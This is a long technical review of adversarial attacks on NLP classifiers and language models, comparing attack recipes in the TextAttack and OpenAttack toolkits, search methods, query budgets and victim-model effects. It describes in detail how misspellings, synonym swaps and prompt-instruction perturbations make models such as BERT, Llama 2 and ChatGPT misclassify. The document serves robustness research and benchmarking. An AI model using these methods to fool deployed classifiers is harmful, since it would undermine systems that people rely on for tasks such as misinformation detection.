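Morris and colleagues compared the success rates of five recipes with the figures in the original papers. They attacked 1,000 random texts from most datasets but only 100 from IMDB, because some attacks would have needed more than four days for 1,000 reviews. The comparison omits TextBugger and PWWS, so it doesn't show how closely those two recipes match the originals.

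The table shows selected results. The BAE attack replaces words with suggestions from BERT, and SNLI is a set of sentence pairs. The figures in brackets are the average shares of words changed, where known.

| Attack | Victim and data | Original paper | TextAttack | Reason given for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, AG's News | 72.5% | 83.4% (19.4%) | None |
| Genetic attack | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% (14.7%) | 73.0% (4.0%) | Stricter language tests |
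| BAE | LSTM, short film reviews | 70.2% | 74.4% (12.3%) | Different word vectors in the victim |
| BAE | BERT, short film reviews | 48.3% | 61.5% (15.2%) | None |
| PSO | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% (11.7%) | 91.8% (6.2%) | More synonyms to choose from |
| TextFooler | LSTM, AG's News | 95.8% (18.6%) | 95.3% (17.2%) | None |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG's News | 86.7% (22.0%) | 79.5% (23.5%) | None |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% (6.1%) | 100.0% (7.2%) | None |

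The genetic attack's success rate fell by 24 points. With only 100 reviews, chance could account for about nine points either way, so something else must have changed. Morris and colleagues had run a faster version of the attack, which uses a different language model to check whether a new word fits and compares that word with the original rather than with the previous replacement. They expected these stricter tests to lower the success rate.

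The other two explanations are less complete. BAE was originally tested on an LSTM trained with word vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together, whereas TextAttack's LSTM used ordinary vectors and was easier to fool with synonyms. This difference cannot explain the 13-point rise against BERT. PSO originally had a separate synonym list for each of three datasets. TextAttack merges the lists, which Morris and colleagues expected to make the attack "slightly more successful". The success rate rose by almost 13 points on SNLI, but only from 91.2% to 91.3% on film-review sentences with BERT.

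Morris and colleagues do not explain DeepWordBug's higher figure. Two plausible causes are the recipe's method of choosing misspellings, described below, and a different LSTM.

The reruns also tested five recipes against BERT on AG's News. TextFooler succeeded on 79.5% of texts, PSO on 79.4%, DeepWordBug on 60.7%, the genetic attack on 18.1% and BAE on 16.9%. These figures are easier to compare than copied ones because the model and dataset are the same, but they still aren't a fair ranking of the methods because the constraints differed. BAE had to keep a cosine similarity of about 0.94, and the genetic attack could change at most 20% of the words, while PSO had no limit on similarity or the size of the change.

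### Where the recipes depart from the papers

A recipe is named after a published attack, but its makers had to fill gaps, fix errors and sometimes leave things out. These changes can make the attack stronger or weaker.

TextAttack's recipe for DeepWordBug uses only the replace-one score, although the temporal tail score did better against LSTMs in the original tests. A comment in the recipe's code quotes the paper as using the combined score with letter substitutions. The recipe can be restricted to substitutions, but by default it tries all four kinds of misspelling on each word and keeps the most damaging one. Unlike the published algorithm, it stops as soon as the label flips.

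This particularly affects the comparison with TextBugger. In TextAttack, DeepWordBug and TextBugger both test their edits, which removes much of the advantage that Li and colleagues claimed for TextBugger. DeepWordBug's code repository now directs users to TextAttack, so recent results reported for DeepWordBug may well come from TextAttack's recipe.

TextAttack's recipe for TextBugger leaves out the published attack's sentence ranking and ranks all the words of the text together, which can take many more queries. For a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, the published attack uses ten queries to rank the sentences and 20 to rank the words in the highest-ranked sentence, for a total of 30 before it edits anything. The recipe uses one query for each word it may edit, which is 200 minus the number of stopwords.

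The recipe now measures a word's importance by deleting the word, as Li and colleagues did, but its 2020 configuration replaced the word with an unknown-word token.

The edits also differ. The recipe does not limit inserted spaces to short words, so "Perfect" can become "Per fect". It replaces characters only with look-alikes, not with neighbours on the keyboard. It chooses replacement words using word vectors adjusted for synonyms, whereas Li and colleagues used ordinary word vectors.

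The similarity test also happens at a different point. The published attack checks similarity only after choosing an edit, whereas TextAttack applies its constraints first and searches only the candidates that pass. If "Perfct" failed the test in the earlier example, TextAttack's recipe would discard it and could then try "Flawless".

**PWWS.** Leaving out the named-entity swap makes the TextAttack recipe weaker, but probably also less likely to change a text's meaning.

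The ranking formula also differs slightly. The paper multiplies each word's weight by the damage ΔP*. TextAttack's search code instead multiplies it by the changed text's score, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct label, without subtracting the original text's score. This adds only 0.01 to every word's damage if the victim starts at 99% confidence, but 0.40 if it starts at 60%, and the larger addition gives the saliency weights more influence.

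Suppose word A has a weight of 0.278 and a damage of 0.10, and word B has a weight of 0.184 and a damage of 0.16. The published formula multiplies weight by damage, which gives 0.028 for A and 0.029 for B, so B goes first. Adding 0.40 to both damages changes the products to 0.139 for A and 0.103 for B, so A goes first.

TextAttack's TextFooler recipe follows the attack's released code where it differs from the paper. Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7 as the minimum similarity between the old and new word, but TextAttack's developers concluded from the code and from test results that the real value was 0.5. They also found that the code omitted a division by π when it calculated sentence similarity. It accepted a change if 1 − θ was at least 0.5, so the angle θ could be at most 0.5 radians. On the correct scale, this threshold becomes 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84. A user who set the recipe's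 angular threshold to 0.5 would allow angles of up to 90°.

An earlier copy of the TextAttack source code set BERT-Attack to consider 48 candidates for each word, as in the original experiments, and included a warning that the attack was "super slow". TextAttack's current documentation gives a default of eight, to keep the running time manageable. If three words can be edited, and each can also be left unchanged, this reduces the number of possible texts from 49³ (117,649) to 9³ (729).

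TextAttack's recipe applies a similarity threshold of 0.2 to every dataset, during the search. One of the attack's creators told TextAttack's developers that the creators had used thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for one set of sentence pairs. They had applied these only after generating all the adversarial texts. On IMDB, the recipe therefore has looser rules on meaning but far fewer words to choose from, and it would take a test to tell which effect is larger.

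### OpenAttack builds its attacks differently

The attacks in Zeng and colleagues' OpenAttack also share text-splitting tools, synonym sources and a definition of the goal. But OpenAttack's source code shows that its version of DeepWordBug keeps the scoring, edits, search and limit on changes together in one program. In TextAttack, a user can move a constraint from one recipe to another. To give OpenAttack's DeepWordBug an edit-distance limit, a user would have to change the attack's code.

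The result is a third version of the same attack.

| | Gao and colleagues | TextAttack recipe | OpenAttack default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | Four rules tested | Replace-one | Replace-one |
| Edit | One of four misspellings, untested | Best of four misspellings | A look-alike for one random letter |
| Excluded words | None | Stopwords | None |
| Limit | Edit distance of 30 | Edit distance of 30 | Five words |
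| Checks for a flipped label | None while editing | For every candidate | Once, after the last edit |

OpenAttack's version has the weakest search in the two toolkits because it never compares one edit with another. Two of its options also appear to be faulty. The letter-swap setting mistakenly calls a scoring function, which would stop the program with an error. The three alternatives to replace-one scoring sort the words in ascending order, so the attack would start with the least important words.

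Other shared components also have their own settings. When OpenAttack looks up WordNet synonyms, it rejects phrases of three or more words and never replaces "be", "is", "are" or "am". Two-word phrases can pass, which would make the text longer. The toolkits also use different default markers for an unknown word. A victim model that recognises only one of them may process the other as an unfamiliar string of letters and punctuation, which could change the word ranking.

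The measurements also need checking, because toolkits report different ones. OpenAttack's program for BAE records the number of queries, the number of changes and a similarity score. TextAttack's usual summary gives success rate, after-attack accuracy, share of words changed and average number of queries, while several of its recipes use similarity as a constraint. A minimum similarity enforced during an attack limits which texts the attack can find, whereas a score measured afterwards only describes the texts it produced.

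### Why the version and the configuration both belong in a report

"We ran TextBugger in TextAttack" doesn't identify an experiment, because the recipes and the software around them have changed. TextAttack's *Releases* records several changes that could affect published results:

- Release 0.2.15 corrected a fault that had made the toolkit report too few queries on average.
- The same release changed TextBugger's default parameters and its way of splitting words, which had not worked properly with look-alike characters.
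- It also corrected the component that uses a language model to suggest words, which had tried the least probable suggestions first. BAE and BERT-Attack both rely on this component. The 2020 reruns came before this release, so BAE's figures in them may include the fault.
- Release 0.3.7 fixed a problem in PWWS and reduced the number of queries that word ranking needs when some words are off limits.

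Two studies could therefore run the same recipe on the same texts and report different query counts even though the attack's method is the same. Readers can find such changes from the version number, whereas a printed configuration would not show that the query counter was wrong. The configuration is still needed because a user can alter a recipe's settings without changing the version, for example by restricting DeepWordBug to substitutions or by raising BERT-Attack's candidates from eight back to 48.

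TextAttack can print an attack's parts and thresholds, so reporting them takes little effort. For DeepWordBug, a sufficient description would give the TextAttack release, the replace-one ranking, the four kinds of misspelling, the edit-distance limit of 30, and the rules on stopwords and repeated changes. It should also name the exact victim model and dataset, since the recipe includes neither.

The toolkit is still in use and still changing. Morris and colleagues describe it as in an "alpha" stage, and release 0.3.11 appeared in August 2026. The documentation now lists 24 attacks, up from 16 in 2020, including three for French, Spanish and Chinese and one that uses invisible characters. The newest dates from 2023. TextAttack has no recipe for LBA or PivotAttack, the label-only attacks from 2026, so anyone who wants to compare them with its older attacks has to add them first and choose their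 constraints.

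## Separating a better search from looser rules and more queries

To test search methods fairly, researchers have to give them all the same search space and count the queries each one uses. In such tests from 2020, success rates differed far more between search spaces than between search methods.

### How large the search space is

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the search space of a text x as

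S(x) = {T(x) : C₁(x, T(x)), …, Cₘ(x, T(x)) are all true}

Here T(x) is any text that the transformation can make from x, and each C is a constraint. Two attacks therefore share a search space only if they use the same transformation and constraints.

If a text has W words and each word has s substitutes, there are (s + 1)^W − 1 changed texts. Each word has s + 1 options because it can also stay as it is, and the 1 subtracted is the original text. The earlier example of 20 words with ten substitutes each has 11²⁰ − 1 changed texts. Trying them all at 1,000 queries per second would take about 21 billion years.

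Constraints can greatly reduce this number. If only five of the 20 words have any allowed substitutes, and each of those has three, there are 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 changed texts, few enough that an attack could try them all.

### What each search method costs

Yoo and colleagues compared five families of search:

- **Greedy search** tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best text and starts again from there.
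- **Beam search** does the same but keeps the best b texts after each round. This helps when the best first edit doesn't combine well with later ones.
- **Greedy search with word importance ranking** is TextFooler's method, which edits one word at a time in a fixed order.
- **Genetic search** starts with 60 texts, each with one word replaced. In each round it combines pairs of texts, preferring those that weakened the prediction most, and replaces one more word in each result.
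- **Particle swarm optimisation (PSO)** also keeps 60 texts. In each round it tries every possible replacement in each text and picks one result at random. It then mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text in the whole group.

The table gives query counts for these methods on the text with 20 words and ten substitutes per word, assuming that an attack can replace each word once. The counts follow from the descriptions by Yoo and colleagues. They exclude the query for the original text but include repeated queries for the same text.

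| Search method | Queries if three edits are enough | Most queries before giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 30 | 200 |
| Ranking by deleting or masking words | 20 + 30 = 50 | 220 |
| PWWS ranking | 20 + 200 + 30 = 250 | 420 |
| Greedy search | 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 | 2,100 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 200 + 1,520 + 1,440 = 3,160 | 15,400 |
| Genetic search | At least 1,190 | 12,400 |
| PSO | 12,000 per round | 240,000 |

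PWWS uses many queries because it tries all 200 substitutes just to decide the order of its edits. If a single edit is enough, it uses 230 queries, while greedy search uses 200.

The gap in queries between ranked and plain greedy search widens as texts get longer, because the maximum number of queries grows in proportion to length with a simple ranking and with the square of length without one. For a 200-word text, the maximum is 2,200 queries with the ranking and 201,000 without it.

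### Comparing search methods in the same space

Yoo and colleagues ran all these methods in three search spaces. The first took substitutes from word vectors adjusted for synonyms, the second from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into small shared units, and the third from WordNet. In all three, a substitute had to have the same part of speech as the original word. The first two also required a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare the words of two texts in context. The word-vector space also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word, and the WordNet space required a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9.

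Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 film-review sentences. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. With three search spaces for each combination of model and dataset, this makes 15 settings. The original genetic and PSO attacks could combine two texts into one that broke the constraints, which Yoo and colleagues corrected. Without this correction, the two methods would have had a larger search space than the others.

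The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by masking words | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Genetic search | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
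| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| PSO | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Moving PSO from the word-vector space to HowNet raised its success rate from 47.2% to 96.6%. All the methods scored between 29.9% and 47.2% in the word-vector space. Even random word order reached 72.3% with HowNet, well above PSO's 47.2% with word vectors. If these two figures had come from separate papers, random order would have looked like the better search method.

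Across the 15 settings, PSO's success rate averaged only 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search's, and PSO used 6.3 times as many queries, excluding one setting where the ratio was far higher. Nearly all of the lead came from the long Yelp reviews. In the nine settings with shorter texts, the average difference was 0.1 points.

The evidence for genetic search is weaker. It had a higher success rate than beam search in one of the 15 settings and used more queries in 11. But it beat greedy search with TextFooler's deletion ranking in 14 settings, so how good it looks depends on the baseline a paper chooses.

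The PWWS ranking usually found more adversarial examples than the simpler rankings. On film-review sentences with HowNet, it raised the success rate against BERT from 53.6% to 73.6%, but also raised the average number of queries from 58 to 205. Plain greedy search reached 78.6% with 214 queries. PWWS used more queries than greedy search in eight settings, all with short texts, and had a higher success rate in only two. On average, greedy search's success rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher. Yoo and colleagues report a 2.5% advantage, which matches the relative difference.

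They also tested ranking by gradients, which needed only 55 queries per successful attack on Yelp with word vectors. That figure is not comparable with the others because computing gradients requires white-box access.

Yoo and colleagues also plotted success against the number of queries allowed per text, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both sets of reviews, the ranked methods led after a few queries, but greedy and beam search later overtook them. Random order beat the masking and deletion rankings only at the smallest budgets, when those two methods were still spending queries on the ranking.

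On SNLI, ranking the words often did not justify the extra queries. With word vectors, greedy search succeeded on 19.8% of the pairs using an average of seven queries, while ranking by masking succeeded on 19.3% using 22. The attack allowed so few substitutes that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words.

A method that also succeeds on difficult texts may need more edits on average, even if it edits easy texts lightly. Yoo and colleagues therefore compared the changes only on texts where every method succeeded. For BERT on Yelp with word vectors, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, PWWS 4.4%, the masking ranking 6.5%, PSO 6.6% and random order 8.2%. PSO, which had the highest success rate, thus changed about twice as many words as beam search, the runner-up. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text, by 47%, compared with 20%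 for beam search. Because the comparison leaves out texts where at least one method failed, it doesn't show how the methods compare on harder texts.

Yoo and colleagues recommend a ranked greedy search for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or PSO otherwise. TextAttack's documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* repeats this advice. For short texts, Yoo and colleagues' own results support beam search over PSO, because PSO used more queries for almost no gain.

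### When the search space hides the differences

A shared search space can still be a poor test of search methods. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) reused the word-vector search space of Yoo and colleagues and added much simpler attacks. One picked words and substitutes at random, kept any change that weakened the prediction, and stopped when the label flipped or it reached a limit.

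On film-review sentences, this random attack succeeded 17.3% of the time with an average of 15 queries, compared with 17.0% and 30 queries for greedy search with the deletion ranking. The random attack had slightly looser rules, because it could change the same word more than once. A version that went through the text only once succeeded 11.5% of the time.

Berger and colleagues traced the similar results to a shortage of substitutes. At a minimum similarity of 0.9, the average word in the table of word vectors had only 0.72 allowed neighbours, before the other constraints removed any. Words with at least one neighbour had 2.63 on average. If the words of a 20-word text were typical of the table, five or six of them would have about three substitutes each. This is close to the earlier example with 1,023 changed texts, too few for a clever search to gain much over a simple one.

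Removing all the constraints created the opposite problem, with every established search method succeeding on at least 99.6% of the film-review sentences and the repeated random attack on 98.7%. But the random attack changed more of the text, altering 37.5% of the words compared with 16.4% for the deletion ranking.

Berger and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's constraints were too strict and its victim models too easy to fool for useful research on search methods. This applies most clearly to short texts in the word-vector space, where Yoo and colleagues found that attack success rates against BERT on SNLI ranged only from 18.3% to 20.1% across search methods. The choice of search method made a large difference on film-review sentences with HowNet, where success rates ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%.

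The length of the text matters too. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried the repeated random attack on long IMDB reviews, where it lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8% with an average of 125 queries. Their own ranked search lowered it to 11.7% with 502 queries, and changed 4.2% of the words, compared with 10.7% for the random attack. A comparison of search methods should therefore include a random baseline. If that baseline does as well as the other methods, the test can't show which search is better.

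### Exchanging search methods between two attacks

The table gives the full results of the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Morris and colleagues ran the search methods of TextFooler and the genetic attack under identical rules. They attacked BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences, both under TextFooler's own rules and under a stricter set they had tuned with human judges.

| Rules | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
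|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Ranked greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| Strict | Ranked greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

Genetic search outperformed TextFooler's search, reversing the published ranking, but only by 3.9 percentage points under TextFooler's rules and 1.4 points under the strict ones. The 1.4-point lead is about 14 texts in 1,000, so it might not appear in another sample. By contrast, switching from TextFooler's rules to the strict ones lowered each method's success rate by more than 80 points.

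Genetic search also used about 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's rules and 164 times as many under the strict rules. An attacker limited to 100 queries per text would probably do better with the greedy search. The experiment therefore shows which method finds more adversarial examples when queries are unlimited, but not which is better with a fixed number of queries.

### How to match the number of queries

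The simplest way to control for query use is to give every attack the same query budget for each text. The budget has to cover every call to the victim model, including those an attack makes before its first edit. With a budget of 50 queries for a 20-word review, ranking the words uses about 20 and leaves 30. TextBugger tries five edits per word, so it can test six words with the remaining queries. TextFooler may have up to 50 synonyms for a single word, though its constraints discard some before they reach the model.

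This probably helps explain why TextBugger beat TextFooler at small budgets in the tests by Guo and colleagues, then fell behind on short film reviews as the budget grew. The same reversal occurred on Yelp, where TextBugger led 38.40% to 32.24% at 200 queries, the two were almost level at 400, and TextFooler led 80.08% to 76.39% at 600. On AG's News and IMDB, TextBugger stayed ahead at all three budgets. These comparisons give both attacks the same query budget but different rules, since only TextBugger can misspell words.

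Budgets also have to suit the length of the text. Guo and colleagues based theirs on the average number of queries that TextFooler needed. For short film reviews, the average was 110, and they set budgets of 50, 100 and 150. For the longer reviews in IMDB, it was 733, and they set budgets of 400, 700 and 1,000.

Anyone setting a budget also has to decide whether it counts the stored answers that TextAttack reuses. In the 20-word example, genetic search requests 600 answers to build its first group of texts, but only 200 different texts have one word changed. It is sensible to count only the different texts sent to the model if the attacker pays per query and can store the answers. Every attack in the comparison then needs the same kind of storage.

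Published query counts for the same search can differ widely. On SNLI with word vectors, Yoo and colleagues report an average of 78 queries for genetic search, and Berger and colleagues report 1,328.5. The success rates are almost the same, at 20.0% and 19.7%. The gap in query counts could come from handling repeated texts differently or from a change in the software.

**Failed attacks.** Average query counts over successful attacks leave out the texts on which an attack tried all its options and failed. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) gives averages over both successful attacks and all attacks for some tests. When the BinarySelect attack could change at most three words of an IMDB review, it succeeded 13% of the time, averaging 32 queries over the successes and 48 over all attacks. When it could change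 any number of words, it succeeded 98% of the time, and the averages were 484 and 504.

A curve of success against queries avoids this problem. For each text, the experimenter records how many queries the attack had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at a budget B is the share of all attacked texts with a count of B or less, so failed attacks stay in the denominator. One long run can supply the whole curve if the attack behaves the same way whatever its budget, but an attack that adjusts its search to its budget needs a separate run for each point.

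Attacks that see confidence scores and attacks that see only labels need separate curves, because one query gives them different amounts of information. Label-only attacks may also need a second plot. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the five label-only attacks had identical success rates, so a success curve could not separate them. They differed in how well they used the remaining queries to undo unnecessary changes. On short film reviews, HQA-Attack changed 25.2% of words with 50 queries and 14.4% with 150, while Guo and colleagues' own attack, LBA, changed 14.0% and 12.1%. LBA's advantage therefore shrank from 11.2 percentage points at the smallest budget to 2.3 at the largest.

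### Whether recent papers match their queries

Recent practice varies. Belde and colleagues compared ways of ranking words using scores, while *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) tested chains of label-only attacks. The table compares their conditions with those of Guo and colleagues.

| Paper | Access | Query budget per text | Limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belde and colleagues, 2025 | Scores | No common budget | Any number of words in the main tests |
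| Guo and colleagues, July 2026 | Scores and labels | Three per dataset, including the opening queries | Loose enough for one attack to change 39% of words on average |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | Labels | 1,000 in the main tests, 100 to 900 in others | 10% of words and a minimum similarity of 0.9 |

BufferSearch, the 2023 attack by Lv and colleagues, raises a separate problem because it carries information from one text to the next. It records how much each replacement has lowered the victim model's score in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, it uses a statistical test to discard replacements that have not done clearly better than a reference candidate, and queries the model only about the rest. On short film reviews, it used 86 queries per text and reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.5%, while TextFooler used 145 and reduced it to 9.5%. Over nine combinations of model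 and dataset, BufferSearch used an average of 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler.

Lv and colleagues also tested six query budgets for each dataset. BufferSearch led by a wide margin at small budgets, but the gap narrowed as the budgets grew. The number of queries BufferSearch needs for one text also depends on how many texts came before it. A fair report would therefore give the total number of queries for the whole set, including any the attacker used on other texts to build the record.

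Belde and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries needed for the ranking itself. Their Hybrid Select divides a text into parts, removes each part in turn, and then repeats this within the part whose removal lowers the score most. Once that part is no longer than a tenth of the text, it tests single words. For a 200-word review split into three parts each time, this takes nine queries to reach a part of seven or eight words, and one more for each of those words. An ordinary ranking takes 200 queries but orders all the words, whereas Hybrid Select has to search again for each further word. Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts according to the length of the text, using results from a separate set of texts.

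The comparison is fairly well controlled because each method uses the same WordNet replacement procedure. On IMDB, against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, a variant that first splits the review into sentences needed 362 queries per success, 15% fewer than the 425 needed by an ordinary ranking. Belde and colleagues give a headline saving of up to 25.82%, but their accompanying example, a fall from 484 queries to 362, compares their method with BinarySelect. The sentence-based variant also changed more of the words, 9% instead of 7%, with nearly the same success rate. Against Llama 3, it needed more queries than the ordinary ranking, 454 compared with 430.

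The comparison with two older attacks is less evenly matched. On IMDB against DistilBERT, PWWS used 1,498 queries per success and changed 5% of the words. CLARE, which uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words, used 29,460 queries and changed 1%. All three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so their ranking depends on whether queries or changed words matter more. Setting the same limit on changed words for every attack would have shown how much PWWS's success rate fell under that limit.

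Chen and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. Their method, OASIS, runs three existing attacks in turn (HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker), moving to the next when one fails or breaks the limits on changes. All three share one budget of 1,000 queries. The victim models included a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained for each task. Against it, OASIS succeeded on 42.0% of the short film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, compared with 37.5% for the best single attack. On Yahoo! Answers, the lead was only 56.5% to 55.8%. On both datasets, OASIS stayed ahead at each of the five query budgets they plotted.

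Chen and colleagues chose the chain for this comparison beforehand by attacking a local BERT model with 100 film-review sentences. Those queries don't count towards the budget of 1,000, and the single attacks had no equivalent preparation. Their seven attacks allow 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains of three, so testing every chain on 100 texts could take up to 21 million local queries at 1,000 per text. One of the ready-made combinations in the comparison includes TextFooler, which normally needs confidence scores, so that combination's result belongs on a label-only curve only if TextFooler ran without them.

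## How the victim model and its input processing change the ranking

Even under the same rules and query budget, the ranking of two attacks can reverse when the victim model changes. One reason is that models split text into units differently, so a typo that erases a word from one model's input may barely change another's.

### What a misspelling does to three kinds of model

Software called a tokeniser first cuts a text into units called tokens, and the model then looks up a vector for each one. Suppose an attack deletes the second "e" from "perfect".

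| Kind of model | Tokens for "perfect" | Tokens for "perfct" | Effect of the typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, such as the early LSTMs | perfect | unknown | Erases the word |
| Subword, such as BERT | perfect | per, fc, t | Replaces the word with fragments |
| Character- or byte-level | p, e, r, f, e, c, t | p, e, r, f, c, t | Removes one letter of seven |

The fragments in the subword row are only examples, because the real ones depend on the model's list of common words and word parts. A byte-level model processes the bytes that encode the characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic look-alike takes two, so replacing the English letter with the look-alike also lengthens the input.

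Against a word-level model, DeepWordBug's replace-one score exactly predicts the effect of the first typo, unless the typo produces another real word, as when "from" becomes "form". All typos in a given word that don't produce a real word have the same effect, so choosing among them at random doesn't weaken the attack.

Against a subword model, the score is only an estimate, because typos such as "Perfct" and "Pefrect" break into different fragments, and one may do more damage than the other. Testing several typos, as TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug does, should therefore help more against BERT than against a word-level LSTM.

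This also affects how misspellings compare with synonyms. A typo removes all the evidence a word gives a word-level model, while a good synonym usually keeps most of the evidence for the correct label. Misspellings have less of an advantage when the model can still recognise part of the word. In the 2018 tests by Gao and colleagues, DeepWordBug's temporal tail ranking cut the word LSTM's accuracy more than twice as much as the character CNN's. The two models also differed in design, so tokenization may not explain the whole gap.

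*Breaking BERT* (2025) still cites DeepWordBug's 2018 results on IMDB reviews and Enron emails as evidence that the attack is effective. Those results predate BERT, so they are a poor guide to how well it works on subword models.

### Processing choices that alter results

Several choices about the data and the victim can favour one attack over another:

- **Lowercasing.** If the victim converts text to lower case, changing "no" to "No" has no effect. A dataset that is already in lower case also makes names harder to recognise, which could weaken the original PWWS attack's entity swap.
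- **Pre-split text.** Some datasets store "isn't" as "is n't" and put spaces around punctuation. This changes the word count and therefore the modification rate. An attack that rejoins the pieces may also give the victim a form it rarely saw in training.
- **Truncation.** BERT reads at most 512 tokens. If each of 30 typos turns one token into three, the text grows by 60 tokens, and the last 60 tokens of a full-length review drop out of view. The label might then flip because the ending has disappeared. Deleting words to rank them has the opposite effect, since it brings later words into view.
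- **Stopword lists.** Common lists include "not" and "no", which can decide the sentiment of a sentence. Protecting them probably costs a misspelling attack more than a synonym attack, because these words have few synonyms.
- **Spelling correction.** Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, note that a spell checker can easily detect character-level attacks, so a victim with one is a different victim.

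Counting texts that the victim already misclassifies as successful attacks raises the success rate more when the victim's initial accuracy is low. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, attacked Llama-3-8B, an open large language model from Meta. The model classified 61.62% of AG's News items correctly before the attack and 43.06% afterwards. They reported a success rate of 30.74%, which excludes the initial errors. Including those errors would have raised it to about 57%.

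### Whether the order of attacks holds across victims

*destroR* ran five attacks on five models for Bangla text and found the same ranking on every model. BAE had the highest success rate, followed by TextFooler, back-translation (translating a text into English and back), paraphrasing and a word-swapping attack. None of these attacks was purely character-level. BAE's success rate ranged from 40.2% on MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, to 64.2% on BanglishBERT. *destroR* attributes MuRIL's resistance to its broader subword vocabulary, but did not test this separately from the other differences between the models.

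All five models had already trained on adversarial examples, which may have affected the order. In an earlier test on one BanglaBERT model without this training, word swapping had the highest success rate of the three attacks that *destroR* introduced, at 30.5% on familiar data. Paraphrasing and back-translation each had a rate of about 13% to 14%. Against the adversarially trained models, word swapping succeeded only 0.2% of the time, while the other two reached 15.3% and 21.5%. The two tests also differed in other ways, so adversarial training may not be the only cause of the reversal.

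Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a less stable ranking on large language models in *PromptRobust*, first released as *PromptBench*. Their attacks edited the instruction in the prompt, such as "classify this statement as positive or negative", but not the text to be classified. Each altered instruction applied to every item in a dataset, so the attacks searched for wording that lowered performance on the whole set.

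Zhu and colleagues measured the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of performance with the altered instruction to performance with the original. The table gives averages over up to 13 datasets, covering tasks from sentiment classification to translation and mathematics.

| Victim | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 13% | 9% | 20% | 21% |
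| Flan-UL2 | 3% | 4% | 14% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 8% | 14% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% | 67% | 68% | 74% |
| Vicuna 13B | 69% | 81% | 80% | 84% |

BERT-Attack ranked first on every model. TextBugger ranked above DeepWordBug on every model except Flan-T5-large, where the order reversed. The smaller gaps between attacks are weak evidence for a ranking, because results varied widely between prompts and datasets. On Flan-T5-large, the standard deviation was 18 points for DeepWordBug and 10 for TextBugger.

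Part of the word-level attacks' lead may come from changes in meaning. In one maths prompt, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address", while DeepWordBug changed it to "calculate the answex". A model that follows TextFooler's version literally has understood the prompt it was given.

Guo and colleagues attacked the text itself, using label-only methods with at most 50 queries per short movie review. LBA changed the fewest words on every victim. TextHoaxer came second on BERT, Llama 2 and Vicuna, but HQA-Attack came second on GPT-4o, where it changed 31.8% of the words compared with TextHoaxer's 32.6%. The success rate, which was the same for all the methods on a given victim, was about 91% on BERT, 89.6% on Llama 2, 96.6% on Vicuna and 71.7% on GPT-4o. A language model with billions of parameters was not always harder to fool than BERT.

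The GPT-4o result would be hard to reproduce. Guo and colleagues give the model's full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which appears to be a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model they attacked.

The ranking of two label-only attacks depended on the victim model in tests by Formento and colleagues. On AG's News, SSPAttack beat TextHoaxer 26.7% to 19.4% against Llama-3-8B, but lost 20.0% to 26.4% against Mistral-7B. The order also reversed on the film reviews in SST-2, though the gaps were only one or two points. SSPAttack won on both models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning.

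Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, also found that larger victim models can be easier to attack. They trained an LSTM, BERT and two versions of Google's Gemma to detect misinformation. Attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. Their benchmark, BODEGA, rates an adversarial example by multiplying three scores: whether the prediction changed, and how similar the text is to the original in meaning and in characters. A higher BODEGA score can therefore come from smaller edits as well as from changing more predictions.

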